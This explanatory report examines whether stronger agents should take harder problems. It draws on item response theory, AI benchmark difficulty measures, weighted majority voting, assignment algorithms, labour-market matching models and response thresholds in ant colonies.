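# Assigning stronger agents to harder problems: ability, difficulty and specialisation in group problem solving

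## Ability, difficulty and group accuracy

A group of agents with several problems to solve must decide who works on which. An agent here is any solver, such as a person, an ant or a computer program. Take a repair workshop with three technicians and three broken machines. Ana is the best technician, Ben is competent, and Carla started last month. One machine has a blown fuse, another a worn bearing, and the third an intermittent electrical fault. Most managers would probably give Ana the intermittent fault, Ben the bearing and Carla the fuse. This is *sorted assignment*, in which stronger agents take harder problems. *Reversed assignment* would give Ana the fuse and Carla the intermittent fault.

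Psychologists, economists, biologists and computer scientists have studied versions of the workshop's choice, and comparing their results requires a few definitions. *Ability* is a number that ranks agents by how likely they are to solve problems of a given kind. *Difficulty* is a number that ranks problems by how unlikely agents are to solve them. A *response function* is a formula that gives an agent's chance of solving a problem, based on the agent's ability and the problem's difficulty.

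### Response functions

Most response functions come from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for educational tests, where students may sit different exams and still need comparable marks. The simplest is the one-parameter logistic model, or Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. With α for ability and λ for difficulty, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − λ))).

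Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla have abilities 2, 1 and 0, and the three faults have difficulties 0, 1 and 2. Their chances of a repair are then:

| | Fuse (0) | Bearing (1) | Intermittent fault (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (2) | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Ben (1) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Carla (0) | 50% | 27% | 12% |

An agent's chance of success depends only on the difference between its ability and the problem's difficulty. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change the table, so it is not meaningful to call an ability of 2 twice an ability of 1. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time.

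Nobody observes these numbers directly. The usual procedure, described in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, is to collect a table of each agent's results on each problem and infer all the abilities and difficulties from it together. A plain failure rate is a poor substitute. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a problem's difficulty depends on how capable the agents who failed it were, as well as on how many failed. For example, if the workshop always gives harder repairs to stronger repairers, Ana, Ben and Carla each succeed on half their machines, and each kind of repair succeeds half the time. The records then can't show that Ana is better than Carla or that fuses are easier than intermittent faults. To find out, the workshop has to vary the assignments occasionally, such as by giving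 Carla a bearing.

Some models describe each problem with more than one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) placed AI models and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on a single scale of capability and difficulty, and the research organisation Epoch AI applies the approach in a running index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* also gives each benchmark a slope, which sets how fast scores rise with capability. Two of its benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. An increase in capability from 140 to 150 lifts a model's expected score by 20 percentage points on the first, from 39% to 59%, and by 47 on the second, from 25% to 72%. A group therefore can't work out where its strongest member is most useful from difficulty alone.

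Once slopes differ between problems, an agent's ability estimate no longer depends only on the share of problems it solves. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, observes that two models with equal accuracy can receive different ability estimates if their errors fall on different questions. This cannot happen in the Rasch model when both agents face the same problems, because the number solved determines the estimate.

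Yes/no questions need a function with a floor, since a guesser gets half of them right. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, a master's thesis on groups of artificial agents, used

P = 1/2 + 1 / (1 + exp(2λ/α)).

Here an agent's accuracy depends on the ratio of difficulty to ability. Every agent is certain to solve a problem of difficulty zero, and every agent's accuracy falls towards 50% as difficulty grows. On a question of difficulty 10, agents of ability 20, 8 and 5 answer correctly 76.9%, 57.6% and 51.8% of the time. When ability and difficulty are equal, accuracy is 61.9%, compared with 50% in the Rasch model. Halmes chose 50% as the floor since an agent that did worse than chance on a yes/no question would be informative, because one could invert its answers.

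Either formula gives an average, which can hide large differences between tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the independent evaluator METR, measures the difficulty of tasks, mostly in software, by how long a human expert needs to complete them. METR then fits a logistic curve for each AI agent to find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For an agent running GPT-5, this was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. However, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A group that knew which of these tasks the agent could do reliably could assign it far better than a group that knew only how long the tasks were.

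### Group accuracy and the weight of each problem

*Group accuracy* is the share of problems that a group solves, weighted by importance where problems differ in value. If a problem has weight w and the group solves it with probability P, group accuracy is the sum of w × P over all problems, with weights that add up to one.

In the workshop, sorted assignment gives each repair a 50% chance of success, so the expected group accuracy is 50%. Reversed assignment gives 88% on the fuse, 50% on the bearing and 12% on the intermittent fault, which also averages 50%. The results can differ if some machines are worth more than others. If the machine with the intermittent fault accounts for half the total value and the other two for a quarter each, sorting still yields 50% but reversing yields only 40%. If the machine with the blown fuse accounts for half instead, reversing yields 60%. At equal weights,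 the shape of the response function determines which assignment gives higher expected accuracy.

Halmes regarded the choice of weights as an open question but leaned towards equal ones, partly because the thesis was about testing groups of agents. If weights rose with difficulty, a group could infer from the weights which problems were hard, and Halmes wanted the group to discover this for itself.

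Weighting every problem equally gives more weight to the levels of difficulty that have more problems. A set of nine easy problems and one hard one mostly measures performance on easy problems, so if two groups differ mainly on hard ones, their averages will be nearly the same. Sun and colleagues examined 25 AI benchmarks and found that in 10 of them, the questions would have to shift by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. They also proved that if nothing is known about where on the scale two models differ, an even spread is the only choice that preserves their average difference in the worst case. A workshop usually has some idea of which differences matter, because it knows which machines come in and what they are worth, and it should weight the problems accordingly.

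Halmes gave a score of 0% to any problem that nobody took up, while even the weakest agent would score at least 50% on a yes/no question. Under that convention, an unattempted problem lowers group accuracy so much that assigning any agent to it usually matters more than finding the right one.

### Several agents on one problem

When a group has more agents than problems, some of them must combine their answers. For yes/no questions, the obvious method is a majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the classic result, the Marquis de Condorcet's theorem of 1785. It assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that the voters' chances of being right are independent. The majority then becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches certainty. Three agents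 who are each right 61.9% of the time reach 67.5% together. Two reach only 61.9%, because a coin toss must settle their ties. Halmes proved more generally that an even-numbered group of equally accurate agents does exactly as well as a group with one member fewer.

When agents differ in ability, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best agent alone. Suppose the workshop must decide whether a repaired motor is safe to return to service. On Halmes's scale the question has difficulty 10, and Ana, Ben and Carla have abilities 20, 8 and 5, so they are right 76.9%, 57.6% and 51.8% of the time. If their errors are independent, their majority is right 68.1% of the time, almost nine points below Ana's own accuracy.

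Weighting the votes fixes this. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) restates a 1982 result by Nitzan and Paroush that the best possible rule gives an agent with accuracy p the weight log(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds of being right. The weights are 1.20 for Ana, 0.31 for Ben and 0.07 for Carla. Ben and Carla together cannot outweigh Ana, so the weighted vote always agrees with her and is right 76.9% of the time.

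If the three accuracies had been 80%, 70% and 70%, the weights would have been 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. The two weaker agents could then outvote the strongest, and they should, because the majority is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the strongest agent alone. With three agents who all beat chance, the log-odds rule follows the best agent if that agent's weight exceeds the sum of the other two, and otherwise takes a simple majority. A simple majority is best when agents are equally accurate, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows for AI agents. The same paper recommends log-odds weights on two-option questions when a group mixes large, accurate models with small, cheap ones.

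The rule assumes that both answers are equally likely beforehand, that the group knows each agent's accuracy, and that errors are independent. Berend and Kontorovich show that when accuracies are unknown, no single rule is best for all possible true values. For agents with very short track records, they analyse a cruder weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half. The group can safely compute this weight from a handful of answers, but cannot exploit one highly competent agent the way it can with log-odds weights.

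Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Voters who share evidence or training also share mistakes, even when they vote in secret. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) notes that log-odds weights for groups of language models also assume independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula for the effective number of independent votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of voters and r the average correlation, gives 2.18 for these nine judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent voters with the same individual error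 patterns would have reached about 94%. On Kohli's other two sets of sentence problems, the best member beat the panel. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the effective number of votes above about 2.6.

### Ability, specialisation and numbers

Halmes gives the common answer to the assignment problem, that the hardest problems should ideally get "more and/or the most able agents". But assigning more agents and assigning abler ones are largely separate policies. Matching Ana's 76.9% on the motor question by majority vote would take roughly 420 agents like Carla, and their errors would have to be independent. Moving agents to a colleague's problem also leaves another problem with less help or none. Evidence that adding agents improves results on a hard problem therefore doesn't show that the strongest agent should be assigned to it.

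Specialisation means that an agent consistently works on one kind of problem, whether or not it is better at that kind. If Carla repairs every fuse for a year, she is specialised in fuses, even though Ana would repair more of them. Practice may or may not make Carla better at fuses. Halmes uses the word differently, for agents whose ability the simulation triples on one chosen problem. At difficulty 10, tripling an ability of 8 raises accuracy from 57.6% to 80.3%. This advantage is closer to what economists call *comparative advantage*, an agent's lead over the others on one problem relative to its lead on the rest. An overall ranking by ability does not show comparative advantage, because it gives each agent a single number for all problems.

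### The argument for the strongest on the hardest

Halmes offers no derivation of the claim beyond the remark that problems differ in difficulty. Spelled out, the argument for sorted assignment needs four premises:

1. **One scale.** A single scale of ability ranks the agents, and a single scale of difficulty ranks the problems.
2. **Largest lead.** The strong agent's lead over the weaker ones is largest on the hard problem.
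3. **Knowledge.** The group can find out who is able and what is hard.
4. **Cost.** The gain from sorting exceeds the coordination cost: the time, messages and errors that arise because several agents work together.

A single scale is a strong assumption. If Ben is the best at bearings, no ranking of the three technicians is right for every machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that voters who are mostly right across a broad class of questions can be mostly wrong on a narrow one, such as court cases in which a witness lies convincingly.

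The size of the lead depends on the response function. In the Rasch table, Ana leads Carla by 38 points on both the fuse and the intermittent fault, which is why sorting and reversing tied.

Telling people's abilities apart can take a lot of data. On questions like the one about the motor, the workshop needs about 27 answers each from Ana and Carla for the gap between them to be twice its standard error. For Ben and Carla, it needs nearly 600 each. Assigning the work also takes time, because somebody has to look at each machine before deciding who gets it, and for a blown fuse the inspection may take as long as the repair.

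The strength of the argument depends on how well evidence from insect colonies, simulations, workplaces, laboratories and teams of AI agents supports these four premises.

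## When the strongest agent should take the hardest problem

A response function is enough to check whether a strong agent's lead is largest on the hard problem. In the smallest case, there are two agents and two problems, and each agent gets one problem and one attempt. The agents are Ana, with ability 2, and Carla, with ability 0. Most of the numbers in this section were calculated for this report from the formulas, not measured in experiments.

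### The strong agent's lead

Give each machine a value w. The expected value of the repairs is then

sorted: w(hard) × Ana's chance on the hard machine + w(easy) × Carla's chance on the easy one

reversed: w(easy) × Ana's chance on the easy machine + w(hard) × Carla's chance on the hard one.

Subtracting the second line from the first and grouping the terms by machine gives

sorted − reversed = w(hard) × Ana's lead on the hard machine − w(easy) × Ana's lead on the easy one.

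So the workshop should send Ana to the machine where her lead over Carla in the chance of success, multiplied by the machine's value, is largest. A machine that Ana would certainly repair is a poor use of her time if Carla would repair it too, and so is a machine that neither of them can repair.

With equal values and the Rasch function, the answer depends on which two machines come in:

| Difficulties | Ana's lead on the harder machine | Ana's lead on the easier machine | Expected repairs, sorted | Expected repairs, reversed |
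|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 46 points | 22 points | 1.46 | 1.22 |
| 2 and 0 | 38 points | 38 points | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 2 | 10 points | 38 points | 0.24 | 0.52 |

A difficulty of −1 means the machine is an easier repair than the blown fuse. In the last row, assigning Ana to the harder machine would raise its chance of being fixed from 2% to 12%, but leaving the other machine to Carla would lower that machine's chance from 50% to 12%.

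For any two equally valuable problems under the Rasch function, sorted assignment does better than reversed assignment exactly when the agents' mean ability exceeds the problems' mean difficulty. An agent's margin is its ability minus the difficulty of its problem. Both assignments have the same average margin, m, and give one agent a margin of m + t and the other m − t, but t is larger under reversed assignment. With difficulties 1 and −1, for example, sorting gives both agents a margin of 1, while reversing gives Ana 3 and Carla −1. The logistic curve is steepest at a margin of zero and flattens equally on both sides. If m is positive, m − t is closer to zero than m + t is, so as t grows, the lower agent's chance of success falls by more than the upper agent's rises. If m is negative, the rise is larger than the fall. If m is zero, the two cancel, which is why sorting and reversing tied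 for Ana and Carla in the original workshop.

Ana's lead over Carla is largest when a machine's difficulty is halfway between their abilities, so she should take whichever machine is closer to that point. She should take the harder machine when both are fairly easy for the pair, and the easier one when both are nearly hopeless.

This result assumes that both problems have the same slope. If luck plays a larger part in the harder repair, making its curve half as steep, Ana's lead on the harder machine shrinks. With difficulties 1 and −1, it falls from 46 points to 24, barely more than her 22 on the easier one.

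### Yes/no questions

Leads also vanish on very hard yes/no questions, because everyone is guessing. Suppose two agents have abilities 10 and 5 on Halmes's scale. With questions of difficulty 6 and 3, giving the stronger agent the harder question yields 1.46 correct answers on average, and giving it the easier one yields 1.44. With difficulties 12 and 6, the averages are 1.17 and 1.24. The stronger agent's lead is 12 percentage points at difficulty 3, 15 at difficulty 6 and under 8 at difficulty 12. It peaks at a difficulty of about 5.3.

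*Complementarity* is the case in which extra ability adds more to success on a hard problem than on an easy one. In calculus terms, the derivative of accuracy with respect to ability must increase with difficulty. For Halmes's function that derivative is

(1/α) × x × eˣ / (1 + eˣ)², with x = 2λ/α.

The gain from extra ability rises with difficulty until x is about 1.54, then falls. Complementarity therefore ends where λ/α is about 0.77 and accuracy is near 68%. An agent would get about the same accuracy by knowing the answer 35% of the time and guessing otherwise. In the Rasch model, complementarity ends where ability equals difficulty and accuracy is 50%. A workshop that knows its success rates but not how they depend on ability and difficulty can't tell whether its problems are past the point where complementarity ends.

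Halmes suggests, as an idea for later work, giving each agent a "preferred zone" of problems whose difficulty is close to its ability. An easier problem would waste the agent, and it would contribute little on a harder one. Halmes adapts the idea from a method for assigning postmen to nearby cities, replacing distance with the gap between α and λ. For agents of ability 10 and 5 and questions of difficulty 10 and 5, the rule gives the harder question to the stronger agent. But both agents are then at λ = α, which is past the 0.77 limit. Under the response function the thesis uses, this assignment gives 1.24 correct answers, fewer than the 1.29 from the reverse.

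### Stakes and chains of tasks

A hard problem that is valuable enough should go to the strongest agent, even if that agent has only a small lead on it. With difficulties 4 and 2 in the Rasch model, Ana should move to the harder machine once it is worth about 3.8 times as much as the easier one. For the questions of difficulty 12 and 6, the harder one must be worth about twice as much. If the easier problem is valuable enough, the strongest agent should take that one instead. With difficulties 1 and −1, Ana should take the easier machine if it is worth more than about 2.1 times as much as the harder one.

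Adding up the values assumes that each success counts by itself, but some work has value only if every part succeeds. Kremer (1993) modelled this kind of production in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product needs n tasks, and each worker has a skill q, which can be read as the chance of doing a task without a mistake. Expected output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together, so two mediocre workers can't replace one good one.

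Suppose that Ana and Carla's two repairs are on the same machine, which runs only if both succeed. Their chances now multiply, so the best assignment depends on the ratio of Ana's chance to Carla's on each repair instead of the difference. With difficulties 4 and 2, Ana is 6.6 times as likely as Carla to succeed on the harder repair and 4.2 times as likely on the easier one. Sorting gets the machine running 1.4% of the time and reversing 0.9%, although reversing was far better when the repairs counted separately. With difficulties 1 and −1, the figures are 53% and 26%. Sorting is better for every pair of repairs in the Rasch model because the ratio always rises with difficulty.

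Giving the stronger agent the harder question can be the worse choice when agents can get answers right by guessing. If agents of ability 10 and 5 must both be right on questions of difficulty 12 and 6, they succeed 34% of the time when the stronger agent takes the harder question and 37% when it takes the easier one. The weaker agent would get the harder question right 51% of the time, mostly by guessing, so the stronger agent would raise the chance of success on that question by only a small factor.

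If the workshop needs only one of the two machines, say because a customer will hire whichever one runs, reversed assignment is always the better choice in the Rasch model. With difficulties 4 and 2, the chance of at least one successful repair is 51% under reversing and 22% under sorting. With difficulties 1 and −1, sorting produces more repairs on average, but reversing is still more likely to produce at least one (97% against 93%).

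Kremer's main conclusion is that workers of similar skill should work together. Suppose two workers each complete a task correctly with probability 0.9, two others do so with probability 0.5, and there are two products that each need two correct tasks. Pairing like with like gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 finished products on average, while mixed pairs give 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90, because a good colleague is worth more to somebody who rarely makes mistakes. Kremer notes that when one worker is there as a backup, like a second pilot, the best match instead pairs the most skilled with the least skilled. If one success is enough for each product, the same four workers finish 1.90 products on average in mixed pairs and 1.74 in like pairs.

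In another version of Kremer's model, tasks follow one another, workers discard faulty items as they go, and the most skilled workers take the last stages. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's studio, where one assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands if the work so far was acceptable. The last stage need not be harder. In the model, a worker is equally likely to make a mistake at every stage, but a late mistake destroys more finished work. To complete 100 items with workers of skill 0.9 and 0.5, the workshop needs about 333 task attempts in total if the better worker goes last, and about 422 if the better worker goes first. The value of the canvas by the last stage would have been reason enough for Rembrandt to paint the faces himself, though an observer could easily conclude that he did so because they were the hardest part.

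### More than two agents

With three or more agents, there are other assignments besides sorting and reversing. In the original workshop, with abilities 2, 1 and 0 and difficulties 0, 1 and 2, sorting and reversing both give 1.5 repairs on average. The average rises to 1.58 if Ana takes the bearing, Ben the fuse and Carla the intermittent fault, with chances of success of 73%, 73% and 12%. Carla will probably fail, but all three agents were less likely to repair her machine than either of the others.

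A manager could easily miss this, because swapping any two technicians in the sorted assignment leaves the expected total at 1.5. The total improves only if all three move at once.

Mathematicians call this the *assignment problem*. Given a table of what each agent would achieve on each problem, the task is to give each agent a different problem so that the total is as large as possible. Checking every possibility soon becomes impractical, because there are n! ways to pair n agents with n problems, which is about 3.6 million for ten and more than two billion billion for twenty. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of n. The American mathematician Harold Kuhn published it in 1955 and named it after the Hungarians Dénes Kőnig and Jenő Egerváry.

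The algorithm works on losses, so the workshop starts with each technician's chance of failure. On the fuse, the bearing and the intermittent fault, these are 12, 27 and 50 for Ana, 27, 50 and 73 for Ben, and 50, 73 and 88 for Carla, in per cent. The manager subtracts the smallest number in each row from that row, and then the smallest number in each column from that column:

| | Fuse | Bearing | Intermittent fault |
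|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Carla | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Every assignment uses one entry from each row and one from each column, so these subtractions lower all the totals equally and can't change which is best. An assignment made entirely of zeros must be optimal. Ben's only zero is for the fuse, which leaves Carla the intermittent fault and Ana the bearing. Larger tables often don't have an all-zero assignment at this point. In that case, the manager covers all the zeros with as few rows and columns as possible, subtracts the smallest uncovered number from every uncovered entry, adds it to every entry covered twice, and tries again.

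Economists encountered the same problem when studying marriage. *A Theory of Marriage* (Becker, 1974) gives a table in which the first man would produce 8 units of household output with the first woman and 4 with the second, while the second man would produce 9 with the first woman and 7 with the second. Matching the second man with the first woman gives the highest single output, 9, but leaves a couple who produce 4, for a total of 13. The other pairing totals 15. A group that makes its most productive match first can therefore end up with a lower total.

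Becker also gives a condition under which the best matching can be found without an algorithm. If raising both partners' traits together adds more to output than the sum of raising each separately, matching high with high and low with low gives the largest total. If it adds less, matching high with low is best, and if it adds the same, every matching gives the same total. Becker thought the rule would also match able workers with able firms, and noted that the economist John Hicks had asserted that pairing in 1948 without proof.

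When difficulty takes the place of one partner's trait, matching high with high requires ability and difficulty to be complementary for every combination of agent and problem in the group. In the Rasch model, this means that even the weakest agent must have a better than even chance of solving the hardest problem. On Halmes's scale, the weakest agent needs an accuracy of about 68% on that problem. If even the strongest agent falls below the model's threshold on the easiest problem, the fully reversed assignment is best. The workshop meets neither condition, so its best assignment is a mixture.

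The argument changes when agents can divide their time. Sattinger (1975), in *Comparative Advantage and the Distributions of Earnings and Abilities*, modelled the assignment of workers to tasks using the time a worker of a given grade takes on a task of a given difficulty. Suppose Ana repairs a fuse in one hour and an intermittent fault in two, while Carla takes two hours and eight. Ana's hourly output exceeds Carla's by half a repair on fuses and three eighths of a repair on intermittent faults, so a comparison of differences would put Ana on fuses. If she spends an eight-hour day on fuses and Carla spends it on an intermittent fault, they repair eight fuses and one fault. But if Carla spends the day on fuses, and Ana repairs the fault before joining her, they repair ten fuses and one fault.

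Ana is four times as fast as Carla at repairing intermittent faults but only twice as fast at fuses, so her comparative advantage is in intermittent faults. The best assignment here depends on these ratios because both kinds of machine have to be repaired, and an hour Ana spends on one kind is an hour she can't spend on the other. When each agent gets a single problem and a single attempt, as in the two-by-two case, it depends instead on the difference between the agents' performance on each problem.

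Teulings (1995) built a model of a labour market in which highly skilled workers are better at every job and have a comparative advantage in complex ones, so the market matches more skilled workers to more complex jobs. Estimates for the Netherlands gave the model some support. But Teulings assumed the comparative advantage in complex jobs, which is close to what an argument for sorted assignment needs to establish.

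Markets can also sort people by stakes. Heckman (2022), in *Notes on "Differential Rents and the Distribution of Earnings"*, presents Sattinger's 1979 model, which ranks workers by skill and firms by capital and matches each firm with one worker. By Becker's condition, the most skilled workers go to the firms with the most capital if skill adds more to output where there is more capital. This sorting can occur even if all jobs are equally difficult. Dupuy (2008), in *The Assignment of Workers to Tasks, Wage Distribution, and Technical Change*, compares models based on comparative advantage with models based on the scale of operations. The two kinds give different wage distributions even when abilities, tasks and the output of every worker at every task are the same. Highly paid people often do difficult work, but this is weak evidence that their lead over others is greatest there, since the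 difficult work may also be where the most money is at risk.

### When no single ranking holds

All the response functions so far give each agent one ability. Suppose instead that Carla trained in electronics before she joined the workshop, and that the three technicians' chances, invented for illustration, are:

| | Fuse | Bearing | Intermittent fault | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 80% | 60% | 78% |
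| Ben | 60% | 70% | 20% | 50% |
| Carla | 50% | 30% | 55% | 45% |

Ana is the best technician on every machine, and the fuse is the easiest machine on average. Sorting by the averages puts Ana on the intermittent fault, Ben on the bearing and Carla on the fuse, which gives 1.80 repairs. The best assignment swaps Ana and Carla and gives 2.20 repairs, because Ana's lead over Carla is 45 points on the fuse and only 5 on the intermittent fault.

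Difficulty can vary between agents in the same way. Halmes simulated twelve agents of ability 5 on questions of difficulty 3, 5 and 6. Nine had triple ability on the hardest question, and the other three had triple ability on the middle one. The group scored 83.9% on the nominally easiest question, 85.25% on the middle one and 87.0% on the hardest. An agent with triple ability on the hardest question is right 81% of the time on that question, compared with 73% on the easiest. The group also did better on the hardest question because more agents specialised in it. Halmes concluded that a valid measure of difficulty has to be specific to an agent.

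Halmes goes further and suggests that a very able agent might struggle with a problem because it is too easy. The example is a puzzle that asks which way a bus in a drawing is driving. In a country that drives on the right, the door would be visible if the bus were heading right. It isn't visible, so the answer is left. According to Halmes, most pre-school children get this right and most adults can't work it out. Halmes cites no study for this and took the picture from a page of brain teasers, so it is at best an anecdote. Even if the claim is true, one trick puzzle is weak evidence about easy problems in general.

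Still, the response function that Halmes proposes for such cases can favour sorting. Each agent's accuracy peaks at 95% where difficulty equals ability, and falls to 61% at a difficulty of zero. For abilities 10 and 5 and difficulties 10 and 5, sorting gives an expected 1.90 correct answers and reversing gives 1.45, whereas reversing did better on the same questions with the ordinary function. If able agents did badly on easy problems, the case for sorting would often be stronger, and the "preferred zone" rule would work well.

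*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, 2023) presents a mathematical model that casts doubt on the ranking of agents. The model has n possible skills, and each agent has a strength between 0 and 1 in each. A problem is a set of p skills, any of which might help, and an agent's strength in a skill is its chance of making progress with it. The agent fails only if every skill in the set fails, so its chance of failure is the product of (1 − strength) across the p skills. Problems with a larger p are easier because they offer more ways to make progress. Geller and Misiurewicz measure an agent at a given level of difficulty by averaging over all problems with that p.

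In a simple version of the model, agents either have a skill or lack it, and they can be ranked perfectly by how many skills they have. With 20 possible skills, an agent with ten leads an agent with five by 25 points on the hardest problems, where p is 1. The lead is 32 points where p is 2 and less than 2 points where p is 10. This mostly supports giving harder problems to the stronger agent, though its lead is smaller at the hardest level than at the next one.

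When agents can have partial strengths, there may be no clear ranking from weakest to strongest. Suppose one agent has strengths of 95% and 5% in two skills, and another has 55% in both. On a hard problem, where only one of the two skills can help, the first agent succeeds 50% of the time on average and the second 55%. On an easy problem, where either skill can help, the first succeeds 95% of the time and the second 80%. The second agent should take the hard problem, but it would be odd to call it the stronger agent, because it does much worse on the easy one.

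Geller and Misiurewicz prove that this can happen in any pattern. For any agent whose strengths are all different and strictly between 0 and 1, and any set of difficulty levels, there is another possible agent who does better at exactly those levels and worse at all the others. The result can fail without these conditions. With only two skills, for example, no agent can do better on the hard problems and worse on the easy ones than an agent whose strengths are both 50%.

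The proof shifts each of the agent's failure rates slightly up or down and shows that some other set of strengths would produce the new rates. So the theorem shows that no perfect ranking can exist for all possible agents, but the reversals it guarantees may be too small to matter. Measurements are needed to find out how often real agents change places by a useful margin.

The rule of comparing leads still works in all these cases, because it needs only a table of chances, not a ranking. But the full table is much harder to estimate than the Rasch model, since 20 agents and 20 kinds of problem require 400 numbers instead of 40. Someone also has to collect the whole table in one place before the Hungarian algorithm can use it. A group without a central record-keeper needs rules that each agent can follow using only what it can observe.

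## Response thresholds and the division of work in insect colonies

An ant colony feeds its brood (the eggs, larvae and pupae), collects food and defends its nest without a manager or any record of which workers are good at which jobs. Each worker acts on what it can sense nearby. In 1984 the American biologist Edward O. Wilson published experiments on what happens when a colony loses the workers that normally do a job.

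Wilson worked with *Pheidole*, a genus of ants with small workers, called minors, and large ones, called majors. Minors usually outnumber majors by between 3 to 1 and 20 to 1, depending on the species, and do most of the work. In three species, Wilson cut the number of minors until majors outnumbered them. Within an hour, the majors performed 1.4 to 4.5 times as many kinds of behaviour as before and were 15 to 30 times as active. They made up for at least three quarters of the missing minors' activity, which was enough for the queen to go on laying and for larvae to grow into adults. When Wilson restored the usual ratio, the majors returned to their old routine about as quickly.

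An hour is little time to learn new work, so the majors could presumably do these jobs all along. Something had kept them from doing so while there were plenty of minors.

### Fixed thresholds

The usual explanation uses two quantities. A *stimulus* is a signal of how urgently a task needs workers, such as the hunger of the larvae. A *response threshold* is the level of stimulus at which an agent becomes likely to take up the task. Duarte, Pen and colleagues (2012) compare this to housework in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*. The person who tolerates dirty dishes least reacts to the smallest pile, and so washes them most of the time.

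Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) showed that a model with fixed thresholds can account for Wilson's observations. If the stimulus is s and a worker's threshold is θ, the worker takes up the task with probability

P = s² / (s² + θ²).

A worker has a 50% chance of starting a task when the stimulus equals its threshold, an 80% chance when the stimulus is twice the threshold, and a 20% chance when it is half the threshold. The stimulus grows at a steady rate, and each worker who does the task lowers it for the rest, so workers don't need to consult each other.

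Suppose a minor worker has a threshold of 10 for brood care and a major worker has a threshold of 40. The brood's need grows by 1 unit a minute, and a minute of care from either ant lowers it by 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, both ants decide afresh every minute, although in the published model a worker that starts a task stays with it for a while.

| | Stimulus | Minor's time on brood care | Major's time on brood care |
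|---|---|---|---|
| Both ants present | 9 | 45% | 5% |
| 40 minutes after the minor leaves | 30 | – | 36% |
| Long after the minor leaves | 40 | – | 50% |
| The minor has just come back | 40 | 94% | 50% |

With both ants present, the stimulus settles near 9 and the minor does nearly all the work. When the minor leaves, the major at first does far too little, so the stimulus rises and the major works more. The stimulus levels off at 40, where the major spends half its time on the brood. The major is then ten times as active as before, although its threshold has not changed. When the minor returns, the two ants together do more than the brood requires, so the stimulus falls and the major goes back to doing little.

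Total care is half an ant's time both before and after the minor leaves. Duarte and colleagues derive the general result that, once the stimulus is steady, the number of workers on a task equals the growth in demand divided by what one worker can do, whatever the thresholds are. Thresholds determine who does the work and how high the need rises before somebody responds. In the example, the brood's unmet need is more than four times as high when the brood depends on the major.

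The rule meets the demand that the stimulus signals, which may differ from what would be best for the colony. Duarte and colleagues let thresholds evolve in 1,000 simulated colonies, each with 100 workers and two tasks. The colonies would have done best to put three quarters of their work into one task, but they kept splitting it about evenly because demand for both tasks grew at the same rate. Within 4,000 generations both thresholds had evolved to zero, so every worker was always willing to do either task. That maximised the total work done, which mattered a lot in this version of the simulation. When the simulation penalised a bad split much more heavily, about a third of the colonies evolved high specialisation, though their split still fell well short of the best one.

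There is good evidence that thresholds exist. *Ants in a Labyrinth*, a paper on threshold models, cites findings from ants, bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and termites. It also notes a lack of direct evidence that colonies do better when their workers' thresholds vary widely.

Wilson proposed another possible explanation for his *Pheidole* results, that majors avoid minors near the brood. *Between-caste aversion as a basis for division of labor* (Wilson, 1985) reports encounters between ants in groups of 40 workers. Where a quarter of the workers were majors, majors that touched minors on or beside the brood turned away in 35 of 42 encounters, compared with only 3 of 55 elsewhere in the nest. Minors rarely turned away from any ant. If majors leave the brood because minors are there, they will take up brood care when the minors disappear, even if the larvae are no hungrier than before.

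Both mechanisms may operate together. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary the brood's needs while keeping the number of minors constant, and then do the reverse. The model's fit to the 1984 data can't distinguish between them, because removing minors changes both their number and the brood's needs.

### Thresholds that change with experience

The fixed-threshold model assumes that workers already have different thresholds. In *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies* (1998), Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg proposed how these differences could arise. They kept the formula for taking up a task but let a worker's threshold fall while the worker performs the task and rise while it doesn't.

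In the main example, a worker's threshold for a task falls by 10 units per unit of time spent on the task and rises by 1 unit per unit of time spent otherwise, within limits of 1 and 1,000. A worker therefore becomes readier to do a task if it spends more than one eleventh of its time on it, and less ready if it spends less. Small chance differences in which workers meet which stimulus can grow into lasting differences in which tasks they do.

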